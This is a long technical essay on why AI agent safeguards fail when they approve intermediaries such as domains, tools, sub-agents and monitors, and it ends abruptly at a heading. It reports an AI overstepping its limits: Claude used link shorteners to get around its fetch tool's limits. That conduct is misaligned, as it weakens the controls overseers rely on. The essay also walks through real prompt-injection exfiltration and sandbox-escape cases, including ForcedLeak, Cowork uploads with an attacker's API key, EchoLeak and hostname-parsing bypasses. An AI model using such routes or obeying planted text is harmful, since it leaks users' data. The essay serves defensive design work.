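# How trust leaks through trusted intermediaries in AI safeguard design

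## The parts of an AI safeguard and where intermediaries come in

An AI safeguard is any arrangement that limits what an AI system may read, do or pass on. It may be a list of permitted websites, a program that blocks large payments, a second model that checks the first one's work, or a person who signs off. Few safeguards examine every piece of content, because there is too much of it and judging it often takes skill that the safeguard lacks. Designers therefore approve an intermediary, meaning anything that stands between the safeguard and the content, request or judgement it must decide on. An intermediary can be a website, a tool, another agent or a monitor. The safeguard then tends to treat whatever arrives through the intermediary as approved, although nobody has checked it.

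### The agent loop

Most of the cases involve AI agents, which are language models that act through tools in repeated steps. The model only takes in and puts out text, and a surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model sends its final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

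Each new prompt normally contains the previous one word for word. A web page the agent fetched at the third step is therefore still part of the model's input at the thirtieth, when the agent may be deciding something unrelated. Once the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter. Because tools can edit files, send messages or move money, the final message to the user may be the least important thing the agent produces.

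### Instructions and data in one stream

A finance clerk treats a transfer request from her manager differently from the same request made by a stranger. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why language models are hard to secure. A model receives everything as one continuous sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, fetched web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers add role tags to show whether each passage came from the developer, the user or a tool, and these tags are supposed to determine how much authority the passage has. For example, the model should use text from a tool as information but never follow commands in it.

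In a prompt injection, text in the material a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. SQL injection is a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind.

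Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a passage. The training passages were identical except for their tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then wrapped a short conversation about gardening entirely in user tags. The probes still rated passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% model reasoning on average and only 2% user text, because the model was going by the style of the text. In a further 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if injection works because models misjudge where text comes from.

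Prompt injection now usually fails against the best models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by the security firm Gray Swan AI and colleagues (2026), reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final message, which is often the only part a user reads. Later models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Yet attacks still succeed on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long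 office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor. Designers therefore have to plan for a success rate that is small but above zero, and for attackers who can often try again by sending another email.

### Lists, gates, monitors and overseers

An allowlist is a list of destinations, tools or actions that the system permits without further checks. If a company puts a document-sharing site on its allowlist, its agents can open any page there.

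A gate is an ordinary program that checks each action against fixed rules before it takes effect. It has to run outside the model. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that many deployments rely on an instruction in the prompt, such as always to ask before deleting, which is not a gate because the model can ignore it and other text can override it. A gate that checks actions one at a time can still miss harmful combinations. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send outside email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. A control may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area with limits on files and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

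A monitor model reads another model's actions or outputs and approves or flags them. It can judge things that no fixed rule captures, such as whether a payment makes sense for the task, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as other language models.

Delegation means that one agent hands part of its task to another. In the arrangement Muruaga describes, an orchestrator agent splits up a task and assigns the pieces to specialised sub-agents, which may delegate in turn. The sub-agents return their answers as text, which is added to everything else in the orchestrator's prompt.

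In scalable oversight, people or weaker models supervise stronger models. For example, a person who cannot judge a long proof alone might have a model search it for errors and then judge the model's objections. Some proposals use nested oversight, in which each model, once approved, oversees a stronger one.

### What "trusted" means

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the safeguard, whether or not it deserves trust. A bank employee who can open the vault alone is trusted in this sense, even if he steals from it. A trustworthy component is one that will not fail. Every trusted component is therefore a liability, and a design usually improves when it needs fewer of them.

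Researchers differ on how far to trust the model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, trust the user and distrust every outside provider of text. They assume the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to work against its user but may mistake planted text for instructions. Muruaga distrusts the model's outputs, along with web pages, tool outputs and messages from sub-agents, and trusts only conventional infrastructure, such as the service that verifies identities, the gate and its rules, and the audit log.

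Muruaga's line is the safer one to design around, but it does not entirely remove the model from the trusted components. Muruaga concedes that the design cannot stop a compromised agent from making a poor choice within its permitted scope and task. If a gate allows payments of up to 500 dollars, the model still decides that a particular claim deserves 100, so it is a trusted component for that decision regardless of where the diagram places it.

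### The confused deputy

The first clear case of a safeguard failing through an approved intermediary did not involve AI. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Staff later gave the compiler a licence to write to files in the system directory so that it could record statistics there on how people used the programming language. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there, found the licence and allowed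 the write, which erased the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the system directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for writing debugging output was correct until staff added the licence.

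Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. The user's request therefore succeeded because of the licence. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

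David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could keep its two authorities apart once someone had built the means, but a model takes in every party's text through the same stream, and nobody has found a way to partition it reliably from within. David C therefore wants designers to use ordinary code outside the model to limit what the system can do, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools. The rule is good, but it seriously limits any agent whose whole job is to read other people's messages and act on them with powers the senders lack.

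### An expense claim

For example, an office agent might have access to a company's mailbox and payment system. An employee emails a claim for a 100-dollar train ticket, with a link to a receipt on a document-sharing site. The harness runs the email tool, and the message enters the agent's prompt. The agent opens the link, reads the receipt and forwards the claim to a checking agent, which compares it with the company's expense rules and replies that the claim is in order. The office agent then proposes a payment of 100 dollars, and a monitor model reads the proposal and approves it. Finally, a gate confirms that the payment tool is on the allowlist and that the sum is below the office agent's 500-dollar limit, and the money goes out.

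At each of these steps the safeguard approves a carrier, and something else comes through with it.

| Step | What the safeguard approves | What comes through unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | The email tool | The text of the message |
| The agent opens the receipt | The document-sharing site | A page that any user of the site could have uploaded |
| The checking agent replies | The checking agent, as a recognised part of the system | The facts behind its answer |
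| The monitor approves the payment | The proposal, as the office agent worded it | The claim and receipt behind the proposal |
| The gate releases the money | The payment tool, the agent's permission and the amount | Whether the company owes the money |

If the employee did not buy the ticket, he might have planted text in the email to steer the office agent, which would be prompt injection, or he might have forged the receipt. A forged receipt contains no instructions, so a model that resists injection perfectly would still accept it, and a filter that looks for planted commands would not flag it.

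The number of checks is also misleading, because all five approvals rest on one email and one uploaded page, both from the employee who stands to receive the money. The checking agent worked from the claim as the office agent forwarded it, the monitor received a tidy proposal that mentioned a successful check, and the gate checked only the tool, the permission and the sum. No step compared the claim with a source the employee does not control, such as the railway's record of the sale. Without the company's knowledge or consent, he has added a false statement to the information it relies on. This is unintended transitivity, which the security researchers Christianson and Harbison called "unintensional transitivity" in 1996.

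## When approval of a carrier becomes approval of what it carries

In the expense claim, a program could check the document-sharing site's name against a list, but nothing about the site could show whether the employee had bought the ticket. In other failures of this kind, too, the safeguard checks a property of the carrier (its name, identity or record), but the decision depends on a property of the item (its origin, truth, destination or authority). As long as reputable carriers mostly carry good items, the carrier is a fair guide to the item and nobody notices the mismatch.

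Online banking had this problem on a large scale. Jøsang recalls in *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007) that banks used to tell customers to look for a locked padlock in the corner of the browser. The padlock meant the connection was encrypted, but customers took it to mean they had reached their bank. Criminals then set up imitation bank sites, and browsers showed the padlock there too.

Similar gaps are now turning up in AI agents. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) deals with commands that are exactly what they appear to be when a user approves them, but that set off further operations. For instance, a package manager may install one piece of software and run others along the way. The paper examines whether the user's approval covers those operations too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that gives a sub-agent only part of the user's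 task. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the software. The tool can confirm which program is calling it, but the action it performs may have little connection with anything the user authorised.

Designers still have a good reason to approve carriers, because full verification takes a lot of work. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) models a service that passes through a chain of intermediaries. With minimal trust, every participant needs a promise from every other, so the work of full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. With three intermediaries, the participants, including the sender and receiver, form 10 pairs. With ten intermediaries they form 66, and at some point people stop verifying and decide to trust.

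Attackers can exploit that decision. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) cites studies that found web merchants with certain trust certificates were more likely to be unreliable or malicious than those without. Careless certifiers might explain this, but the paper's analysis suggests that public trust networks would probably remain vulnerable even if every certifier were perfectly diligent.

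### Trust that nobody consented to

Christianson and Harbison described the underlying problem in a 1990s position paper, *Why isn't trust transitive?* Trust is transitive if, whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, A also trusts C. They use "unintensional transitivity" for cases where B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. The odd spelling looks like a play on "intensional", which philosophers use for statements that depend on how a person thinks of a thing. For example, someone may trust a trader under one name and distrust him under another, without realising that he is the same man.

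*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Alice trusts Bob, and Bob decides to trust Rob. If trust is transitive, Alice now trusts Rob too, even though she believes he is an attacker. If Bob doesn't tell her, she may not find out until it is too late.

Public keys show how far this can spread. A public key is a number that anyone can use to encrypt messages to its owner or check the owner's signature, provided they know whose key it is. Certification authorities are organisations that vouch for who owns a key. Christianson considers a small tree with authority A at the top and authorities B and C below it. B serves clients D and E, and C serves F and G. E wants G's key and trusts B to provide it. B doesn't have the key, so it asks A, which has to get it from C. E can use the key only by assuming that A is right to trust C.

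Since a client of C may also want the key of a client of B, trust has to run up and down the tree. All the authorities therefore end up trusting one another, and every client has to trust all three, although E chose only one. In a tree of several hundred, a careless or dishonest authority that E has never heard of could supply a false key for G, and E would then encrypt confidential messages to an attacker. Christianson considers such a hierarchy "hopelessly risky".

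Whether trust has to spread like this depends partly on what we mean by it. Christianson separates trust from reliance, which passes along a chain automatically. If Alice relies on Bob for something and Bob relies on Carol for it, Alice relies on Carol, even if she doesn't know Carol exists. Trust also requires that Alice could be harmed if Bob lets her down. Suppose Bob issues certificates that software meets a security standard, and Carol runs the tests for him. The tests are public, so if Alice has the skill to run them herself, she doesn't have to trust Bob or Carol. She still relies on Bob, because only he may issue the certificate.

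Trusting someone is also different from believing that they are trustworthy. Alice may think highly of Bob without ever depending on him. She may also trust him despite her doubts, because she has no alternative or because an insurer will cover the loss. Christianson uses "trust" much as engineers do when they call a component trusted, meaning that it has the power to do damage.

The difference between reliance and trust matters most to a designer. An agent system has to rely on websites, tools and other agents, but when it can check a result itself, it doesn't have to trust whoever produced it. Christianson uses the term "trust confinement" for the general aim of limiting how much trust a design requires from its users.

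A chain can also fail when everyone in it is honest. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. He recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him, but she does so because she would like to go out with him. Bob told the truth and was right to trust Carol, but his experience was evidence only of how she treats him, and Alice gets a worse deal.

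Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, to see where the proof fails. Carol tells Alice something. Bob trusts Carol, so he would believe it if he knew what Alice knows. Alice considers Bob's beliefs reliable, so she should believe it too. The argument never assumes that Bob is honest, which is a sign that something is wrong. The mistake is to suppose Carol's words would mean the same to Bob as to Alice.

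In his counterexample, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's encryption key and faces a shutdown while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string. Bob knows this means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice takes the message literally and forms a false belief, although Bob has told her nothing.

### The case for passing trust along

Jøsang, a computer scientist who works on formal models of trust, holds that trust can pass along a chain under certain conditions. He distinguishes trust that someone does a thing well (functional trust) from trust that someone recommends well (referral trust). If Alice asks Bob to suggest a mechanic and he suggests Eric, Alice needs referral trust in Bob and Bob needs functional trust in Eric, but Bob doesn't need to be able to repair cars himself.

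The chain can be longer, as long as the last link is functional trust, all the earlier ones are referral trust, and every link is for the same purpose. Suppose Bob is Alice's babysitter and Eric is Bob's mechanic. Jøsang points out that this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with either her child or her car. He also wants recommendations to be first hand. If Bob knows no mechanics but Claire recommends Eric to him, Bob should pass on her recommendation unaltered and not turn it into his own opinion. *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, adopts the same distinction and says that only referral trust is transitive, within the same scope.

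Jøsang and Christianson disagree less than they seem to. In Jøsang's account, Alice asks Bob for a recommendation and decides how much weight to give it, so she consents to whatever she takes from him. Christianson objects to a rule under which Alice would end up trusting Eric without deciding anything.

Jøsang's conditions also help explain what goes wrong in AI safeguards. A company might put a document-sharing site on its allowlist because the site stores files reliably and doesn't attack its visitors. That is functional trust, and the site has never recommended a file. If the company's agent then treats the files as approved, it acts as though the company had referral trust in the site, although nobody made that judgement.

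In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi think that such models still leave out too much. Someone who is good at a task may be bad at judging others who do it, so Alice needs separate grounds for believing that Bob is a good evaluator. They criticise Jøsang for considering only whether a recommender is sincere, since a sincere person may know nothing about mechanics.

Trust in someone's willingness is also harder to transfer than trust in their skill. Alice can't count on Eric to work as carefully for her as he does for Bob if he does it out of friendship, but she can if he works only for money and she pays him the same. Delegating a task doesn't necessarily transfer trust either. If John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting and she hands the registration to Peter, John can be confident that the meeting will go well without trusting Peter, because Mary may be ready to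 step in if he fails.

### Discounting a recommendation

Recommendations are rarely certain, so Jøsang developed subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r good experiences and s bad ones, belief can be calculated as r/(r + s + 2), disbelief as s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2), so uncertainty falls as experience grows. If Alice has followed 18 of Bob's recommendations and 16 turned out well, her opinion of him as a recommender is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If Eric has done 38 jobs for Bob and 36 were good, Bob's opinion of Eric as a mechanic is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

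Jøsang and Bhuiyan's *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* gives a rule for combining Alice's trust in Bob with Bob's opinion of a claim. Alice multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief in the claim by her own belief in Bob, and treats the rest as uncertainty.

| Alice's opinion of Eric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Disbelief | 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.04 |
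| Uncertainty | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.24 |

Alice's doubts about Bob make her less sure about Eric but give her no reason to think he is a bad mechanic. If we convert the result back into experience, Bob's 38 jobs shrink to about six good repairs and a third of a bad one. Belief falls further in longer chains. With an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) at every link, it drops to 0.729 after three links and to about 0.35 after ten.

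An allowlist that covers everything a site delivers in effect gives the site an opinion of (1, 0, 0). The rule then applies no discount, so Alice adopts Bob's opinion unchanged. Large networks may even depend on such links. *Trust transitivity in social networks* analyses how trust spreads through random networks under its own simple rule, and finds that in large networks the average trust between two members vanishes unless a certain fraction of the links carry absolute trust.

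Several recommendations can make up for some of the loss, but only if they are independent. Suppose Claire also recommends Eric, and Alice's opinion by that route is again (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). If she combines the two as separate evidence, her belief rises to about 0.82 and her uncertainty falls to about 0.14. But if Bob and Claire have both only repeated what Dan told them, she has counted Dan's experience twice. Jøsang warns about such hidden dependencies among people who vouch for public keys in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*. Alice should first use what both friends say about Dan to work out how far to trust him, and then apply that trust once to Dan's opinion of Eric. She can only do so if they tell her that Dan was the source.

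### Doubts about the formulas

Jøsang himself later criticized such formulas. Bhuiyan, Jøsang and Xu, in *An analysis of trust transitivity taking base rate into account*, argue that trust has no objective transitivity because it is a human mental phenomenon. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh (2012), in *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, call every mathematical operator proposed so far for trust transitivity ad hoc. They expect any simple model to predict human trust rather poorly. They suggest that Alice treat a recommendation as evidence for assessing hypotheses about Eric.

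It is also hard to say which formula is best because, as Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015) note in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, researchers have no benchmark for comparing or validating the models. Their paper uses a newer discounting rule that counts part of Alice's uncertainty about Bob in his favour. If she would give an unknown recommender even odds of being reliable, the same two opinions yield (0.765, 0.0425, 0.1925), a small change from (0.72, 0.04, 0.24).

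The right discount also depends on how bad recommenders behave. Muller and Schweitzer illustrate this with a classroom game in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*. Each student has a secret integrity score, the probability that he reports his past dealings with a classmate honestly instead of making up a report. A report of eight good experiences and two bad ones must be false if everyone has had only nine turns, but it may well be true after a hundred. The way a student lies also matters, since a friend's inventions may stay close to the truth while a stranger's may have nothing to do with it.

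Muller and Schweitzer prove that Alice can't calculate what a recommendation is worth without assumptions about these things, so any formula that doesn't state its assumptions has hidden ones. They also prove that subjective logic's rule for chains doesn't fit the statistical model it uses to turn experience into opinions.

*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* (Muller, 2023) establishes a more general limit on models that combine chaining (using recommendations) with fusion (learning from new evidence). Muller requires only that a model's numbers could represent some coherent set of beliefs about how people behave, and that these beliefs respond to evidence as probability theory requires. Given a few natural rules about uncertainty, no model with both operations can meet this standard, except trivial ones in which nobody learns anything.

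The contradiction comes from the rule that new evidence never increases uncertainty. If enough people tell Alice conflicting things, she again knows nothing about Eric, even though no report should have made her less certain. One solution is to drop the rule, but Muller prefers to keep it because he thinks of uncertainty as a measure of how little evidence there is, and Alice has more evidence than she did before.

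*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* shows how to build a network of recommendations in which a tiny change to one opinion reverses the final verdict, so even a slightly inaccurate model can get the verdict wrong. Muller thinks such a network is unlikely to arise in practice and expects that good practical models exist. This is reasonable for ordinary customer ratings, but less reassuring for a safeguard, because an attacker may be able to choose some of the reports.

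Even a well-calculated trust score loses much of its meaning when it is passed on. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers an AI agent that sends a trust score to another company's agent. The second agent receives the score without the conversation it was based on, the weight given to each piece of evidence, or the reasoning that led to the number, and it works under different norms. The paper recommends that a system refuse to act on such a score if it can't assess it independently.

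### Four questions to ask of any intermediary

If designers have no formula for how much trust survives a chain of intermediaries, they have to look at what each intermediary does. The following questions synthesize the arguments above and come from no single author.

1. Does the check look at the carrier or the item? A padlock, a certificate and a place on an allowlist all describe carriers. They are evidence about the item only if something connects the two.
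2. Who can put things into the carrier? These people can add to what the system trusts, whether or not its owner has ever heard of them. For a company's own price list they may be three employees, and for a public website they may be anyone.
3. Does the carrier judge what it passes on, or only forward it? A carrier that only forwards can't justify referral trust. One that does judge needs to be competent at judging this kind of item, and it needs access to the relevant facts.
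4. What does acceptance unlock? Jøsang compares an old rope in a fire drill with the same rope in a real fire. People think it equally likely to break both times, but only in the fire is it sensible to climb down it. In the same way, a source may be good enough for a summary and not for a bank transfer.

In the expense claim, the first question has the same answer for the message, the receipt and both verdicts. The system accepts each one because of where it comes from. The answers to the other questions vary.

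| Intermediary | Who can put things in | Judges or forwards | What acceptance unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | Anyone who can write to the mailbox | Forwards | The message enters the office agent's prompt |
| Document-sharing site | Any user of the site | Forwards | The receipt counts as evidence for the claim |
| Checking agent | The office agent and, through it, the employee | Judges whether the claim fits the expense rules | The office agent proposes a payment |
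| Monitor model | The office agent and, through it, the employee | Judges the proposal as worded | The proposal goes on to the gate |

Removing the document-sharing site from the allowlist would achieve little, even though strangers can upload to it, because the employee could attach the same forged receipt to his email. Making the two models more intelligent would help only if the forgery were clumsy or the claim implausible, since they can judge only by the facts he gives them.

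A better fix is for the company to confirm the sale with the railway, which no one does now. The company would still rely on the site to deliver the receipt, but it would trust the railway, which has no stake in the claim, rather than the site or the employee about the sale. For a 100-dollar ticket, the company may reasonably skip this check. But if it later raises the office agent's payment limit from 500 dollars to 50,000, all four approvals will work exactly as before, and a forged receipt could release a hundred times as much money.

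## Approved web domains

The company in the expense claim approved the document-sharing site by its domain, the part of a web address that names the site. A domain allowlist should stop an agent from sending private data to strangers and keep it away from sites where strangers have planted hostile text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends a strict allowlist for agents in regular use. Under such a list, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a widely used sales system, could reach only the customer database and Salesforce. An attacker who took over the model through prompt injection could then not send the records to his own site.

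Designers mostly rely on lists of approved domains to control outgoing data. Willison (2026), whose blog collects cases of data theft through AI agents, argues that an attacker needs three things: an agent with access to private data, a way to put text in front of it, and a way to get the data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and he thinks the third is generally the easiest to remove. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) calls the domain allowlist the primary defence against this kind of theft, but much of the guide is about popular domains that shouldn't be on one.

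### How a request for a page can leak data

An agent that fetches a page also sends data, because the site receives the full address requested. That address can contain much more than a domain, and sites commonly log every address requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which planted text gets the model to request an address on the attacker's site that includes, say, the user's email address or the title of a private document. The attacker then reads this information in the site's log. The attack works whatever the page contains, and the model may never mention the request to the user.

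The request can also happen without anyone clicking. Software loads images automatically, and messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that a link in an agent's message can therefore leak data as soon as the message arrives.

*Silent Egress* (2026) measured this risk in a test system with automatic previews. Attacks caused an unwanted outgoing request about 89% of the time, and safety checks on the model's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Leading models resist injection far more often than the test system did, but the miss rate is a concern with any model, because checking what the model tells the user can't reveal what its tools have sent. In the same study, splitting the data over several requests, which can get past a filter that checks each request alone, reduced the leak rate by 73%.

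Users can't easily notice leaks. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), they typically approve a whole tool, such as web search, and never see the individual addresses it requests. Even detailed logs often truncate long addresses.

### Sites that forward elsewhere

Many legitimate sites use redirects, which send a visitor on to another address. If a safeguard checks only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to one the attacker controls. OpenAI gives this as a reason why lists of trusted sites are not enough. The safeguard should check every address in the chain before the agent's software follows it. *LLM WikiLeaks* (Navi, Feldman and Nassi, 2026) likewise recommends unwrapping addresses that contain other addresses, layer by layer, and refusing the request unless every service along the way is on the approved list.

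Agents sometimes take such detours with no attacker involved, so a filter on addresses has to withstand an agent that is only trying to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour observed in Claude, including the use of link shorteners, services that redirect a short address to a longer one, to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

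### Domains that change hands

In 2025 the security firm Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form for potential customers on their website, and the answers go into the sales system. Noma entered instructions in one of these forms. When an employee later asked the agent about the entry, the agent put customer data into the address of an image, which the employee's browser then tried to load.

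Salesforce defended against this with a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load things from. But the policy still included a domain whose registration had expired, as Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*. Noma registered the domain and received the customer data in its own logs, because the browser checked the name correctly but nobody had checked whether Salesforce still owned it. The domain cost five dollars, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

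Salesforce took back the domain, corrected the policy, and began blocking its agents from producing links to any domain that the customer's administrators had not listed. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July and the new rule to 8 September, six weeks later. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* says that customers' administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need or risk disruption. Because the new list also consists of domain names, the same gap will open again if one of those domains expires and nobody notices.

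### Domains where anyone can have an account

By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send traffic only to a specific list of domains. The list includes the domain of Anthropic's API, through which other programs use Claude. Anthropic runs this domain properly, but anyone can open an account there and store files in it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how PromptArmor exploited this. PromptArmor planted text that included a key to the attacker's own account, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to that account, where the attacker could retrieve them.

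The filter confirmed that the files were going to Anthropic, but it should also have checked that they were going to the user's account there. We would make the same mistake if we approved transfers to a bank and let the agent choose the account number.

Superhuman, an email assistant, allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Docs. The same domain hosts Google Forms, so planted text in one email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a default list of approved domains for its browser that included a service where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive, so even the default settings let an attacker collect data through an approved domain.

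PromptArmor points out similar problems with domains that companies have good reasons to approve. Coding agents need GitHub and npm to download software, but anyone can publish there, so an agent could upload private data to a public page. Wildcards, which approve every name with a particular ending, are worse. A company may approve all names under Amazon's cloud domain to reach its own storage there, but any other customer, including an attacker, can register a name under that domain too.

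Approving such sites also defeats the list's other purpose, which is to keep hostile text away from the agent. An attacker can publish instructions on GitHub as easily as he can collect data there, and the agent will find them on an approved domain.

### Servers that make requests for others

If an approved server fetches pages or images on request, an agent can reach an attacker through it while contacting only the approved server. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* places EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in a family of attacks in which the model puts conversation data into an image address and either the browser or an approved server fetches the image. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft service fetched the image, so a policy that checked only the browser's connections would not have blocked the leak. The safeguard should also check the address that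 the service is asked to fetch. To close the gap, the operator can make the service apply the approved list to its own requests or take the service off the list.

The repair is much harder, however, when the filter's operator doesn't run the approved server. Vercel Sandbox runs code for AI agents in an isolated environment. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that the sandbox's firewall runs outside this environment, where the agent's code can't change it. When the code opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the name of the requested server and checks it against the approved list. If the name is on it, the firewall normally passes the rest of the traffic through without decrypting it.

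Two months after Tuttle's article, the security firm AIR found a way around this firewall. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the method exploits how servers check digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. Code in the sandbox could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. The firewall read the approved server's name correctly, but a real check would also have to cover what that server does next. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but it said Vercel did not yet know how to fix it. Until then, the only sure way for customers to reduce the risk is to approve fewer servers.

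GitLab (2026) describes a more serious incident, in which an agent escaped its sandbox through a flaw in a package proxy and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The proxy, a server that downloads software on behalf of others, was on the sandbox's allowlist.

### Two readings of one name

A filter can also misidentify the server an agent is contacting. This happened in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where one part of the sandbox checked the server's name against the approved list and another part made the connection. The researcher Aonan Guan found that the two parts could interpret the same string differently, so the filter could approve a listed server while the software connected to an unlisted one. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that the flaw affected releases up to version 2.1.89 and was present for about five and a half months.

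The filter checked its own interpretation of the name when it should have checked the server the software was about to connect to. The general fix is to have one program interpret the name, reject anything malformed, and pass the result to the part that connects. Otherwise, each additional layer that interprets the name adds another chance of a mismatch.

### OpenAI's exact-address rule

A company might respond to these failures by making the list of approved domains very short. That works for an agent with a narrow task, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes domain lists as impractical for general-purpose systems that retrieve material from many sources. OpenAI adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through without thinking.

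OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address was already public, rather than whether the site is reputable. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for that address in the crawler's index and lets the agent load the page if it finds an exact match. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

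This removes most of the leak because the index can't depend on what the user said. Suppose planted text tells an agent to add the user's account number to an address on a well-known site. A domain list would let the request through, but the index almost certainly wouldn't contain that address, because nobody had a reason to publish it.

The rule also deals with several of the failures above without having to detect them. A public address may redirect to an attacker, but it can't carry the user's account number there. The new owner of an expired domain would see only requests for addresses that were already public. The rule would not prevent theft through uploads, such as the one through Anthropic's API, because uploads don't need to put any data in the address.

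OpenAI promises only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address. The page may still contain false information or instructions meant for the agent. In the expense claim, a private link to a receipt would probably not be in the index, so the system would ask a person before opening it. That person would see a warning about leaking data, which has nothing to do with whether the receipt is genuine.

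### The leak that remains

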